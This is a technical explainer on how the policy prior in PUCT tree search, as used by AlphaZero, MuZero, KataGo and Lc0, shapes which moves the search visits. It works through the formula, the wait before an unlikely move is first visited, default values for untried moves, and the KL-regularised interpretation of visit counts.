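# How the policy prior in PUCT tree search holds play near what the network was trained on

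## The search, the two networks and the claim about them

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with no knowledge beyond the rules. It beat a champion program in each game. Many later programs share its design, in which one learned function suggests moves, another evaluates positions, and a search uses both to look ahead. A formula called PUCT makes the search explore moves more if the first function rates them highly. This may be one reason such a search seldom chooses a move merely because the second function overrates it.

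### Two learned functions

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150. No computer can follow every line to the end, so a program has to search only part of the tree of possible moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used one neural network to make the tree shallower and another to make it narrower. The value network estimates the result of the game from a position, on a scale from -1 (loss) to 1 (win), so the search can stop there. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played, so the search can concentrate on a few likely moves.

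Their program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. Its policy network had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped training on human games and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. AlphaZero also uses a single network with two outputs, though people still speak of its policy network and value network.

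A move's prior is the probability the policy network gives it before any search at that position. This value stays the same for the whole search. It isn't a prior in the Bayesian sense, because no rule of probability revises it as evidence comes in.

### One simulation, and then a move

The program builds a tree rooted at the current position by running simulations, each a single descent in four steps.

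1. Starting at the root, the program picks a move with PUCT, then a reply with the same formula, and so on until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. It adds that position to the tree and stores the prior of every legal move there.
3. The value network evaluates the new position. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the true result instead.
4. The program carries the value back up the path. Each move on the path gains one visit and a new average value. The sign flips at every turn, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

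AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end with a fast, crude policy and mixed the result with the value network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program trained without human games, dropped these playouts and evaluated unfinished positions using only the learned estimate.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. When the simulations end, a program playing to win chooses the move with the most visits, which may not have the highest average value. Silver, Huang and colleagues preferred visit counts because they are less sensitive to outliers. One wrong evaluation can inflate the average of a move with three visits far more than that of a move with three hundred. If the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed, AlphaGo searched for longer.

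Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger than its networks are alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, it reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the policy network's most likely move.

### The PUCT formula

At each position in the tree, the program picks the move *a* for which this sum is highest:

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation from the simulations through *a* so far, from the perspective of the player to move. P(a) is the prior for *a*. N is the total number of visits to all moves at this position, and n(a) is the number of visits to *a*. The exploration constant c scales the second term.

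The second term is a bonus proportional to the move's prior. If two moves have equal visits, one with ten times the prior gets ten times the bonus. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits it and grows slowly as the search visits other moves, so a neglected move can come back into consideration, though one with a tiny prior may wait a long time for its first visit. The priors dominate early on, but the averages do after enough simulations. The prior affects Q(a) only indirectly, by influencing which evaluations the program collects without changing their values.

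How much weight a given c puts on the prior depends on the scale of Q. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules, measures value from 0 to 1. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set MuZero's c to 1.25, plus a term that grows with the number of visits but adds only about 0.04 after 800. The program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts from 2.5, which gives the prior the same weight because the program's value scale is twice as wide. AlphaGo set c to 5.

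The formula comes from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and must divide a fixed number of pulls between finding a good machine and using it. A standard method, UCB1, scores each machine by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger for machines the gambler has seldom tried. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári applied UCB1 at every position of a game tree, treating each move as a machine, and called the result UCT. UCT has no prior, so it has no basis for preferring one move to another until the first results come in.

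Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, added a predictor that gives each machine a weight, with the weights summing to 1. Later papers usually cite the 2011 journal version. Rosin had Go in mind, where even a simple predictor can offer useful first guesses among hundreds of moves. His rule subtracts a penalty that is proportional to 1/weight and shrinks as the pulls go on. He proved that over n pulls the expected shortfall, compared with always pulling the best machine, grows no faster than √(n log n)/M, where M is the weight on that machine. The bound for UCB1 with K machines is √(K n log n). Constants aside, the predictor improves the guarantee when M exceeds 1/√K, which is about 0.06 with 250 moves, and makes it far worse when M is 0.001.

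AlphaGo's formula keeps the idea but multiplies a bonus by the prior, whereas Rosin's subtracts a penalty that depends on the inverse of the weight. Silver, Huang and colleagues called their formula a variant of PUCT and cited Rosin, but the proof covers Rosin's formula, not theirs. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes the variant as the most common selection rule in AlphaZero-style search.

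### How the policy comes to copy the search

AlphaZero's training games supply a record for every position: the visit distribution π, meaning each move's share of the visits when the search ended, and the final result z. Training adjusts the network to lower

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the result. The second is smallest when the policy's probabilities p equal the visit shares π, so the policy learns to copy what the search ended up doing. The next round of games starts from these better priors, the search improves on them again, and the cycle repeats. In chess AlphaZero went through 44 million games this way.

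This loop ties the prior to trained play, meaning the moves and positions that the networks met often in training. Moves end up with high or low priors depending on how often earlier searches visited them. MuZero is an extreme case. It works without a list of legal moves beyond the root of its tree because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues report, the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

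Self-play would narrow quickly if the program always repeated the moves it rated highest, so AlphaGo Zero's developers added randomness. Random noise made up a quarter of each move's prior at the root, which gave every move some chance of being tried. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program also chose moves with probability proportional to their visit counts instead of always playing the most visited one.

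The value network has less to learn from than the policy network. Each move in a game yields a policy target, but all the game's positions share one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) says this scarcity can slow the value network's training.

### Why the top-rated move is probably overrated

If a program had no policy network and took the move its evaluator rated highest, that move would tend to be worth less than its rating, even if the evaluator had no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the general argument in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average. The chosen option is worth at most as much as the truly best one, so its estimate is, on average, right or too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that experimenters run into the same bias when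 they adopt whichever treatment measured best.

The effect grows with the number of moves being compared. Suppose 100 moves are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the formula for the expected maximum, which for 100 moves is about 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. The top-rated move is therefore overrated by about 0.25 on average, or 12.5 percentage points of winning chance if draws are ignored. With only 5 moves, the expected maximum is 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the overrating drops to about 0.12. Considering fewer moves therefore helps even if the evaluator is no more accurate on those that remain.

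Picking an overrated move does harm only when the moves differ in quality. Suppose 5 of the 100 moves are good and the other 95 are worse by 0.15, with the same errors as before. The top-rated move is then one of the bad ones about two times in five. A policy network that kept only the 5 good moves would remove the problem, but it has to keep the right ones, because 5 moves drawn at random would include no good move about three times in four.

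Overrating is probably less severe in real positions than in the example. Equal true values are the worst case, and correlated errors cause less overrating than independent ones. Positions one move apart give the network similar inputs, so its errors on them are likely to be correlated. The search also averages the network's evaluations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that averaging over a large subtree lets the network's errors cancel, whereas the minimax search of traditional chess programs, which assumes the best move for each side at every turn, carries the largest errors up to the root. Averaging works for scattered errors, but if the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

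Smith and Winkler's remedy was to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. PUCT does not adjust the estimates, but instead makes it harder for some moves to collect enough visits to be chosen.

### Two ways to profit from a bad evaluation

Evaluator exploitation means that a search chooses a move because the value network overrates the positions that follow. It can happen whenever the search has enough options and the value network makes errors, even if the opponent isn't clever. Opponent exploitation means that an opponent steers the game into positions that the program misjudges, which can happen even if the program never searches.

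An opponent can bring about a position that the value network misjudges, and AlphaZero's own search can then choose an overrated move there. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) trained an opponent to beat a specific AlphaZero player at Go. The opponent learned to bring about a board that AlphaZero evaluated as a win until the very end, when AlphaZero passed and lost. The value network had rated the pass at 1.0, a certain win. The prior on passing was so low that the move entered the search tree only at the end of the game, too late for the search to find its true value. In one instance, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but AlphaZero still passed because the pass already had so many visits. The paper's best guess was that the network had seen such boards only at the start of its training and had since forgotten them.

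### The claim in three premises

The claim about the prior concerns evaluator exploitation, and it needs three things to be true:

1. The prior keeps the search near trained play.
2. The value network is more accurate near trained play than far from it.
3. Without the prior, the search would exploit the value network's errors.

"Near trained play" has to cover the positions the search examines as well as the move the program finally makes, because a search could choose an ordinary move because of its evaluations of very strange positions ten moves later. PUCT applies the prior at every position in the tree, for both players, so the premise extends to the continuations it examines. The search is selective by design. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues say the network made up for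 this by concentrating on the most promising lines.

The premise about accuracy fits what people generally expect of learned functions. When AlphaGo's developers first trained a value network on complete human games, it memorised results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on others. Taking each training position from a different game brought the two figures to 0.226 and 0.234. Accuracy also matters to the whole training loop. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* points out that search improves on the policy only while its value estimates are accurate enough under that policy. Still, a high prior doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows a position in which AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value output predicts a loss. The premise requires only a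 difference on average, across many positions. Even without such a difference, the prior could still reduce overrating by leaving fewer candidates, as in the example of the 100 moves.

Testing the third premise requires comparing the same program with its usual prior and with a uniform one, which gives every legal move the same probability. AlphaGo's developers tested versions with parts removed, but they measured playing strength, which can't settle the question alone. If 800 simulations are spread evenly, each move gets about 23 in a typical chess position and about 3 in Go. A program that searches so thinly may well lose because it doesn't see far enough ahead, rather than because it overrates a move. To show evaluator exploitation, a test has to check whether the chosen moves were worth less than the value network's estimates indicated.

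## How a move's prior sets the visits it gets

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. For simplicity, every simulation through A returns 0.2, through B 0, and through C 0.5. C is the best move, although the policy network rates it last. Let c be 1.25, and let a move with no visits have a value of 0. Each cell below gives a move's value plus its bonus just before the simulation starts, and PUCT picks the move with the largest sum.

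| Simulation | A | B | C | Pick | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 + 0.31 | 0 + 0.44 | 0 + 0.19 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 + 0.29 | 0 + 0.62 | 0 + 0.27 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 + 0.36 | 0 + 0.38 | 0 + 0.32 | A | 3, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 + 0.31 | 0 + 0.44 | 0 + 0.38 | A | 4, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 + 0.28 | 0 + 0.49 | 0 + 0.42 | B | 4, 2, 0 |
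| 7 | 0.20 + 0.31 | 0 + 0.36 | 0 + 0.46 | A | 5, 2, 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 + 0.28 | 0 + 0.39 | 0 + 0.50 | C | 5, 2, 1 |
| 9 | 0.20 + 0.29 | 0 + 0.41 | 0.50 + 0.27 | C | 5, 2, 2 |
| 10 | 0.20 + 0.31 | 0 + 0.44 | 0.50 + 0.19 | C | 5, 2, 3 |

The first row is a tie because N is 0, which makes every bonus 0. Here the tie goes to the move with the highest prior. C's bonus then rises for six simulations before the search tries C. After evaluating C, the search picks it every time, but a program that stopped after ten simulations would still play A, which has five visits to C's three. C matches A's visit count at the twelfth simulation and passes it at the thirteenth.

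If all three moves had returned the same value, only the bonuses would have separated them. PUCT would then have kept the ratio P(a)/(1 + n(a)) about equal across the moves, which makes visits roughly proportional to priors. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out this property in describing KataGo, an open-source Go program. He adds that a search with few simulations usually strays little from the prior. The visit distribution thus begins as a rough copy of the policy, and differences in value pull it away as the search goes on. (How far they pull it has an exact answer in terms of a KL penalty, which the next section gives.)

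### The wait for a first visit

Call the move that has nearly all the visits so far the favourite. Take another move with prior p and no visits, and let g be the gap between the favourite's average value and the default value that the search assigns to the unvisited move. Since n is 0 for that move, its bonus is c p √N. The favourite has a bonus too, but it is only about c P/√N, where P is the favourite's prior, and it shrinks as the search proceeds. If we ignore it, the search first tries the other move when

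c p √N > g, or N > (g / (c p))².

The wait varies with the inverse square of the prior, so a prior ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer. The table gives the wait in simulations for g = 0.2 and c = 1.25. The third column adds back the favourite's bonus, assuming the favourite has a prior of 0.8 and has had every visit. The last column uses the simple formula with MuZero's c, which starts at 1.25 and grows.

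| Prior | Simple formula | With the favourite's bonus | With MuZero's growing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 400 | 250 |
| 0.001 | 25,600 | 27,200 | 13,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2,560,000 | 2,580,000 | 260,000 |

The simple formula works well for very unlikely moves and poorly for fairly likely ones. Even when values are equal, a move waits roughly P/p simulations, because visits then follow priors. That is why C waited seven simulations in the example, although the formula gives fewer than two. A's own bonus was still 0.28 when C overtook it.

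Schrittwieser and colleagues define the growing term in MuZero's c as log((N + 19,653)/19,652). After 260,000 simulations, this term has raised c to about 3.9, which cuts the longest wait in the table by a factor of ten. With either version of c, every move with a prior above zero eventually gets a visit, though a low prior can delay it.

These waits are for values from -1 to 1. MuZero's scale from 0 to 1 halves the gap to 0.1 for the same difference in winning chances. With a constant c, the simple formula then gives waits a quarter as long.

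Solving the formula for the prior gives the lowest prior at which a move gets a visit in a search of a given length. With the same gap, c and favourite as in the third column, a search of 800 simulations tries only moves with priors above about 0.007. A hundred times as many simulations lower that cut-off to about 0.0006, so searching longer weakens the prior's influence, but slowly.

### The value of a move the search has not tried

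An unvisited move has no average value, so the programmer has to choose a default, called the first-play urgency. The gap g depends on this default, which can matter more than c.

In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues gave untried moves a default value of 0, the value of an even position. If the favourite's value is 0.8, the gap is 0.8, and by the simple formula a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 4,100 simulations. If the favourite's value is -0.3, every untried move looks better than the favourite, and the search tries all the legal moves once before it settles on any. So in a losing position, the prior sets the order of first visits but doesn't exclude any move.

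Sources disagree on whether AlphaZero's default value of 0 for unvisited moves meant a draw or a loss. The *Alphazero Primer*, from the developers of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), reads it as a draw. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reads it as a loss, arguing that AlphaZero's values ran from 0 to 1. The Crazyhouse program described in that paper first treated unvisited moves as draws, but its search spread over too many moves in bad positions, so its developers changed the default to -1, a loss. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* also uses -1, and MuZero's default of 0 means a loss too, because its scale runs from 0 to 1. Treating unvisited moves as losses makes moves with low priors wait much longer for their first visit. In an even position, with a c of 2.5 and a default of -1, a move with a prior of 0.01 waits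 for about 1,600 simulations.

Other programs base an untried move's default value on the value of the position. KataGo takes the current position's average value and subtracts 0.2 √E, where E is the total prior of the moves already visited. The reduction is 0.14 when the visited moves cover half of the prior, and nearly 0.2 when they cover 95 per cent. The gap in the table above is therefore about what KataGo's rule produces late in a search if the favourite is worth no more than the position's average. Lc0 makes a similar reduction, with a default setting of 0.33. The reason given in its primer is that untried moves are probably worse than tried ones because they have lower priors, and that they get worse as their priors fall.

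Other methods assign unvisited moves a less pessimistic value. *MiniZero* (2023) averages the values of the visited moves and adds one imaginary loss in board games, but leaves the loss out in Atari games to encourage exploration. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses the plain average of the visited moves. It also explains that the choice matters even in a large search, because the tree branches so fast that positions deep inside it always have unvisited moves.

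Cazenave (2021), in *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, measured how much the default affects strength at Go, playing 400 games for each comparison with the same network on both sides. The baseline version set the default to the average over the moves explored at that position. Against it, a version with a constant default in the middle of the value range won 13 per cent of games at 32 evaluations per move and under 2 per cent at 256. A version that used the best average among the explored moves won 38 per cent at 32 evaluations and 27 per cent at 512. Cazenave's explanation is that a default set too high makes the search shallow, because it tries every move before going deeper, while one set too low leaves alternatives to the best move unexamined for too long. A constant default can be too high in some positions and too low in others.

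These games make it harder to judge how much credit the prior deserves for preventing evaluator exploitation, because two programs with the same policy network and the same c can differ severalfold in how long they ignore an unlikely move. The games provide no direct evidence about exploitation itself.

### After the first visit

Once a move has been visited, its own evaluation replaces the default. If that evaluation is well above the favourite's average, the move gets nearly all the later simulations, as C did. Each of these simulations extends the search further into the game after that move, so the value network's first evaluation makes up less and less of the average.

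Suppose the value network mistakenly rates the first position after an unlikely move at 0.8 and correctly rates everything beyond it at 0. The move's average falls to 0.4 on the second visit and to 0.2 on the fourth. If the favourite is worth 0.2, and the search had run about 400 simulations before first trying the unlikely move, it returns to the favourite after five visits to the unlikely one. An isolated error uses up a few simulations but cannot change which move is chosen. If the network overrates the whole region beyond the move, the average stays high and the search keeps visiting the move.

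Even then, the move must get more visits than the favourite before the program will play it. In a search of 800 simulations where the favourite has a prior of 0.8 and a newcomer has a prior of 0.01, the newcomer gets its first visit after about 400 simulations, all of which went to the favourite (third column of the table above). Even if the newcomer received every remaining simulation, it would only tie. A move in such a search therefore needs a prior of about 0.01 to be played, somewhat higher than the 0.007 it needs to be visited at all. If several other moves have shared the early visits, the favourite has fewer and the newcomer has a better chance.

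AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the tree below the move it had just played, with all its statistics, and started the next search from it. A move that earlier searches favoured can therefore start a turn with visits already counted, and a newly considered move also has to make up that difference.

If the most visited move leads the second by more than the number of simulations left, no other move can overtake it, and some programs then stop searching as usual. Cazenave proposed giving all the remaining simulations to the runner-up, then playing whichever of the two has the higher average. This removes part of the runner-up's lag in visits but relies more on averages. Lc0 does the opposite. Its "smart pruning" setting, described in Lc0's *Engine parameters*, stops searching moves that can no longer become the most visited. At the default of 1.33, it drops them somewhat before catching up becomes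 impossible. An unlikely move that might have received its first visit late in the search then gets none.

The lag comes from choosing the most visited move, so it would exist without any policy network. The prior lengthens it by letting the move it favours build up a large lead in visits before the search has tried the alternatives, which would not happen with a uniform prior.

### Several unlikely moves in a row

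The N in the formula is the number of visits to the moves at one position. A position deep in the tree gets far fewer visits than the root, and the search doesn't try an unlikely move there until that position itself has had enough visits.

Suppose a good plan consists of two unlikely moves, each with a prior of 0.01, separated by one obvious reply from the opponent. By the simple formula, with g = 0.2 and c = 1.25, the search tries the first move after 256 simulations. The position after the opponent's reply then needs 256 visits before the search tries the second move. If the first move looks better than the favourite as soon as the search tries it, nearly all later simulations follow it, and the search finds the second move after a little over 500 simulations in total.

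Now suppose that the first move is a sacrifice, which looks bad until the search has found the second move. Its average stays 0.2 below the favourite's, so the search returns to it only when the bonus, c p √N/(1 + n), exceeds the gap g, which requires N to be about 256 (1 + n)². The root therefore needs roughly 17 million simulations for the move to collect 256 visits. MuZero's growing c reduces this to about a million, still far more than any search it ran in training.

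This is good evidence for the first premise of the claim that the prior keeps the search near trained play. A line of several moves that the training searches passed over will hardly ever enter the tree unless its evaluations are attractive from the start. That exception is the dangerous case for evaluator exploitation, because if the value network overrates the position after the first odd move, the search quickly adds the rest of the line to the tree.

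Another limit is that the priors at a position always add up to 1, however strange the position is. After an odd move, the search immediately examines whichever continuation the policy network rates highest, even if the network was never trained on anything like that position. PUCT penalizes each unlikely move but doesn't account for how unfamiliar the resulting position is. If the game itself has reached a strange position, the search starts there and applies no penalty for the moves that led to it.

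### Temperature and the exploration constant

Apart from changing c, the simplest way to change the prior's influence is to apply a softmax temperature. The program raises every prior to some power and rescales the results to add up to 1. A power below 1 brings the priors closer together, and one above 1 spreads them apart.

AlphaGo used a temperature of 0.67. The formula in the paper by Silver and colleagues raises the policy to the power of the temperature, which would turn a ratio of 100 to 1 between two moves' priors into about 22 to 1. The more common definition uses the power of 1 divided by the temperature, so higher temperatures bring the priors closer together and 0.67 would spread them further apart. Lc0 uses that definition with a default of 1.36, which turns 100 to 1 into about 30 to 1.

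AlphaGo's c of 5 also held the search less tightly to the prior than the c of 1.25 in the examples. For a move with a prior of 0.01, a value gap of 0.2 and a favourite with a prior of 0.8, the simple formula gives a wait of only 16 simulations when c is 5. This is far too low because the formula leaves out the favourite's bonus, which the larger c also increases. With that bonus included, the wait is about 125 simulations, compared with 400 when c is 1.25. Raising c further brings the wait towards 80, the ratio of the two priors, but going below 80 requires a flatter policy, which a higher temperature provides.

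AlphaGo had two policy networks, one trained to predict human moves and a stronger one trained further by self-play. The search worked better with the weaker, human-trained network. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play training had aimed at the single best one. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move may usually be right, but the search has little chance to correct it when it is wrong.

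### Noise and forced playouts in training

In self-play, AlphaGo Zero added noise from a Dirichlet distribution to the prior at the root. This distribution produces random sets of numbers that add up to 1, and with the setting for Go, 0.03, most of the total falls on a handful of moves. The noise makes up a quarter of the prior, so about 7 of the 362 possible moves (361 points and the pass) gain a percentage point or more in any one search. By the earlier arithmetic, that is enough for a first visit within some hundreds of simulations, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move. Each search draws new noise, which favors a different handful of moves. The noise affects only the root, however, so it does not shorten the wait for a first visit to the second unlikely move of a plan.

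Training can work even when each search is too short to try every move. MuZero learned an effective policy in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with 6 simulations per move, fewer than the 8 possible actions that Schrittwieser and colleagues count.

Wu saw in informal tests that a good move whose prior had been raised by the noise could get a poor first evaluation and then no further visits. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to any root move that has received at least one. The minimum is √(k P(a) N), where k = 2 and P(a) is the prior after the noise is added. For example, with KataGo's c of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.05 that looks 0.5 worse than a strong favourite would get about 3 visits out of 1,000 from PUCT, but the minimum raises this to 10. Since the minimum grows only with the square root of N, bad moves take up a smaller share of the visits in a longer search.

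Most of the moves noise brings up are bad, and the policy would learn to predict the wasted visits if they stayed in the training data. So KataGo subtracts the forced visits afterwards, as long as PUCT would not have chosen the move without the forcing, and drops any move left with a single visit. Wu calls this policy target pruning. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* later added forced visits and pruning to a different training method, and found that the program learned more from the same amount of play.

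These devices bear on the claim about the prior mostly through their effect on training. In self-play, they let the program try moves it would otherwise rarely search, and the policy learns the ones that turn out well. In a match they are normally off, so the search relies on the priors learned in training. KataGo turns off the noise even during training, in the quick searches that choose most of its self-play moves, to make those moves as strong as possible.

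### Searching only a sample of the moves

PUCT delays visits to an unlikely move, but Sampled MuZero can leave the move out altogether. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, designed it for problems with too many possible actions to list, such as controlling a simulated body. Whenever the search adds a position to the tree, it draws K moves at random from a proposal distribution, usually the policy itself, and considers only those moves there, however many simulations it runs.

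The chance that a move with prior p appears at least once in K draws is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 50, that chance is 39 per cent at a prior of 0.01, about 5 per cent at 0.001 and 0.5 per cent at 0.0001. As in MuZero, noise gives other moves a chance at the root.

Among the sampled moves, the prior can have much less effect than it does without sampling. If the program samples from the unmodified policy, PUCT uses each move's share of the draws in place of its prior. A move with a prior of 0.001 that is drawn once in 50 draws is then searched as if its prior were 0.02. If the favourite has a prior of 0.8, this move gets its first visit after about 130 simulations instead of about 27,000. Where actions are continuous, the same one is practically never drawn twice, so all the sampled actions have equal weight. The policy then affects the search almost entirely through which actions are sampled.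 If one of them leads to a position that the value network overrates, PUCT does very little to stop the search from favouring it.

In Go, Hubert and colleagues trained versions with K set to 15, 25, 50 and 100, one run each. With 50 of the 362 moves, the program came close to the strength of one that considered them all. In Ms. Pac-Man, 2 sampled actions were too few, but 3 were nearly enough. A footnote in the paper suggests that so little is lost because MuZero, with a limited number of simulations, only visits the moves with high priors anyway. For most moves in a short search, then, having to wait for a visit has much the same effect as being excluded.

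Later methods also use a short list of moves. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* replaces AlphaZero's rules for choosing moves with sampling without replacement, so no simulations go to duplicates. It reports its largest gains when simulations are few. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on this method and Sampled MuZero. Its search, too, can be expected to improve on the prior only if the value estimates are reliable.

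## The visit counts as the answer to a KL-penalised problem

AlphaGo's developers put PUCT together by hand, without a proof of what it optimises. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) later showed that AlphaZero's visit distribution approximates the policy that maximises expected value minus a penalty for straying from the prior. The penalty is a KL divergence, and its weight shrinks as the search gets longer. With this result, we can calculate how large an evaluation error has to be before it outweighs the prior.

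### Rewriting PUCT

Grill and colleagues first turn visit counts into shares, adding one imaginary visit to every move so that no share is zero:

s(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

|A| is the number of legal moves, and n(a), N and c mean what they did before. They then define a weight:

λ_N = c √N / (|A| + N)

Putting both into PUCT gives the same rule in a different form. The program picks the move with the highest

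Q(a) + λ_N P(a) / s(a)

The bonus depends on how a move's share of the visits compares with its prior. A move whose share is half its prior gets a bonus of 2λ_N, and a move whose share is twice its prior gets λ_N/2.

Now take any way of dividing the visits, s, and score it by

Σ s(a) Q(a) − λ_N KL(P‖s), where KL(P‖s) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/s(a))

The first term is the average value of a move drawn at random according to s. The second term is zero when s equals the prior, and it grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. A search that maximises this score therefore gives every such move a share above zero.

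The slope of the score with respect to s(a) is Q(a) + λ_N P(a)/s(a), which is the PUCT formula. An extra visit to one move also slightly lowers the other shares, since they must all add up to 1, but this correction is the same whichever move gets the visit, so it doesn't change the ranking. Each simulation therefore adds its visit where the score rises most steeply. Early in a search there have been few visits, so each new one changes the shares a lot and they can overshoot.

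### The exact solution

When the score is at its maximum, every move has the same slope. If two slopes differed, moving a little share from the lower to the higher would raise the score. Calling the common slope α and solving for the share gives

s(a) = λ_N P(a) / (α − Q(a))

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the exact solution in terms of the search, as the division of visits that makes all the PUCT scores equal.

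α has to be larger than the highest value, or some share would be negative or infinite. Raising α lowers every share, so only one α makes the shares add up to 1. It lies between the largest Q(a) + λ_N P(a) and the largest Q(a) plus λ_N. Grill and colleagues find it by repeatedly halving that interval, and Frankston and Howard use Newton's method.

In the earlier example with three moves and c = 1.25, the search had visited A five times, B twice and C three times after ten simulations. At that point, λ_N is 0.30 and α is 0.60. The table compares the visit shares, including the imaginary visits, with the exact solution. The last column shows the results for 800 simulations with the same values.

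| Move | Prior | Value | Visit share, 10 simulations | Exact solution, 10 simulations | Exact solution, 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

After ten simulations, a program that picks the most-visited move still plays A, while the exact solution already gives C the highest probability. The visit shares get a penalised score of 0.222, compared with 0.233 for the exact solution and 0.175 for the prior.

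The closed form also gives how long a move waits for its first visit. For a move with no visits, 1 + n(a) is 1, and the solution reaches that count when c P(a) √N equals α − Q(a). This is the earlier condition with the favourite's bonus included, because α is the PUCT score that the favourite has to fall to. Q(a) here is the default value of an untried move, which the penalised problem takes as given and does not justify.

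### What the proofs cover

Grill and colleagues prove two things about a single choice, assuming that every prior is above zero. One is the result about the steepest slope. The other is that PUCT never picks a move whose visit share is already larger than its share in the exact solution for the current values. The visit shares therefore keep being pushed towards that solution, which Grill and colleagues call tracking.

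How closely they track it is harder to say. If the solution stayed constant throughout the search, no visit share would differ from it by more than

(|A| − 1) / (|A| + N)

For a chess position with 35 moves and 800 simulations, that limit is 0.04. For Go, with 362 moves, it is 0.31, which rules out very little. The proof also shows that no move's share can exceed its target by more than 1/(|A| + N), the equivalent of one visit, so any larger error must be a shortfall.

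The exact solution changes during a real search, because λ_N changes with every simulation and each new evaluation alters an average value. In the example, C's share in the exact solution was 11 per cent after seven simulations, when C still had its default value of 0. The eighth simulation evaluated C at 0.5, and the share jumped to 43 per cent. C's visit share was then only 18 per cent and needed several more simulations to catch up. Deeper in the tree, the values also shift as different replies come to look best. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) note in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that, in tree search generally, later simulations evaluate a different way of playing from earlier ones.

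*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* analyses searches that use a penalty of this kind directly. It proves that they converge exponentially fast to the solution of their penalised problem, compared with a polynomial rate for PUCT. The faster convergence is useful only if the values in that solution are accurate.

The exact solution to the penalised problem must have at least as high an expected value as the prior, measured by the search's own values, because the prior has zero penalty. Visit counts don't guarantee this. After four simulations in the example, A had three visits, B had one and C had none. Choosing in proportion to those visits would average 0.15, while choosing in proportion to the priors would average 0.175 because it would sometimes play C. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* starts from this weakness, as described in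 its abstract: AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy network if some moves at the root go unvisited. The exact solution's guarantee still depends on the values the search has collected, so if the value network overrates a move, shifting probability to that move counts as an improvement even if it makes play worse.

### How big a lead outweighs the prior

Once N is much larger than the number of legal moves, |A|, λ_N is close to c/√N, so a search a hundred times longer has about a tenth of the penalty. Grill and colleagues describe λ_N as decreasing, but under their definition it rises until N equals |A| and then falls. With c = 1.25 and 35 legal moves, it peaks at 0.106, then falls to 0.042 after 800 simulations and 0.0044 after 80,000. In Go, it peaks at 362 simulations and is only 7 per cent lower at 800. Much of this early behaviour comes from the imaginary visits, which make up nearly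 a third of the total after 800 simulations in Go. In MuZero, c grows during the search, which slows the later decline, but the analysis leaves this out.

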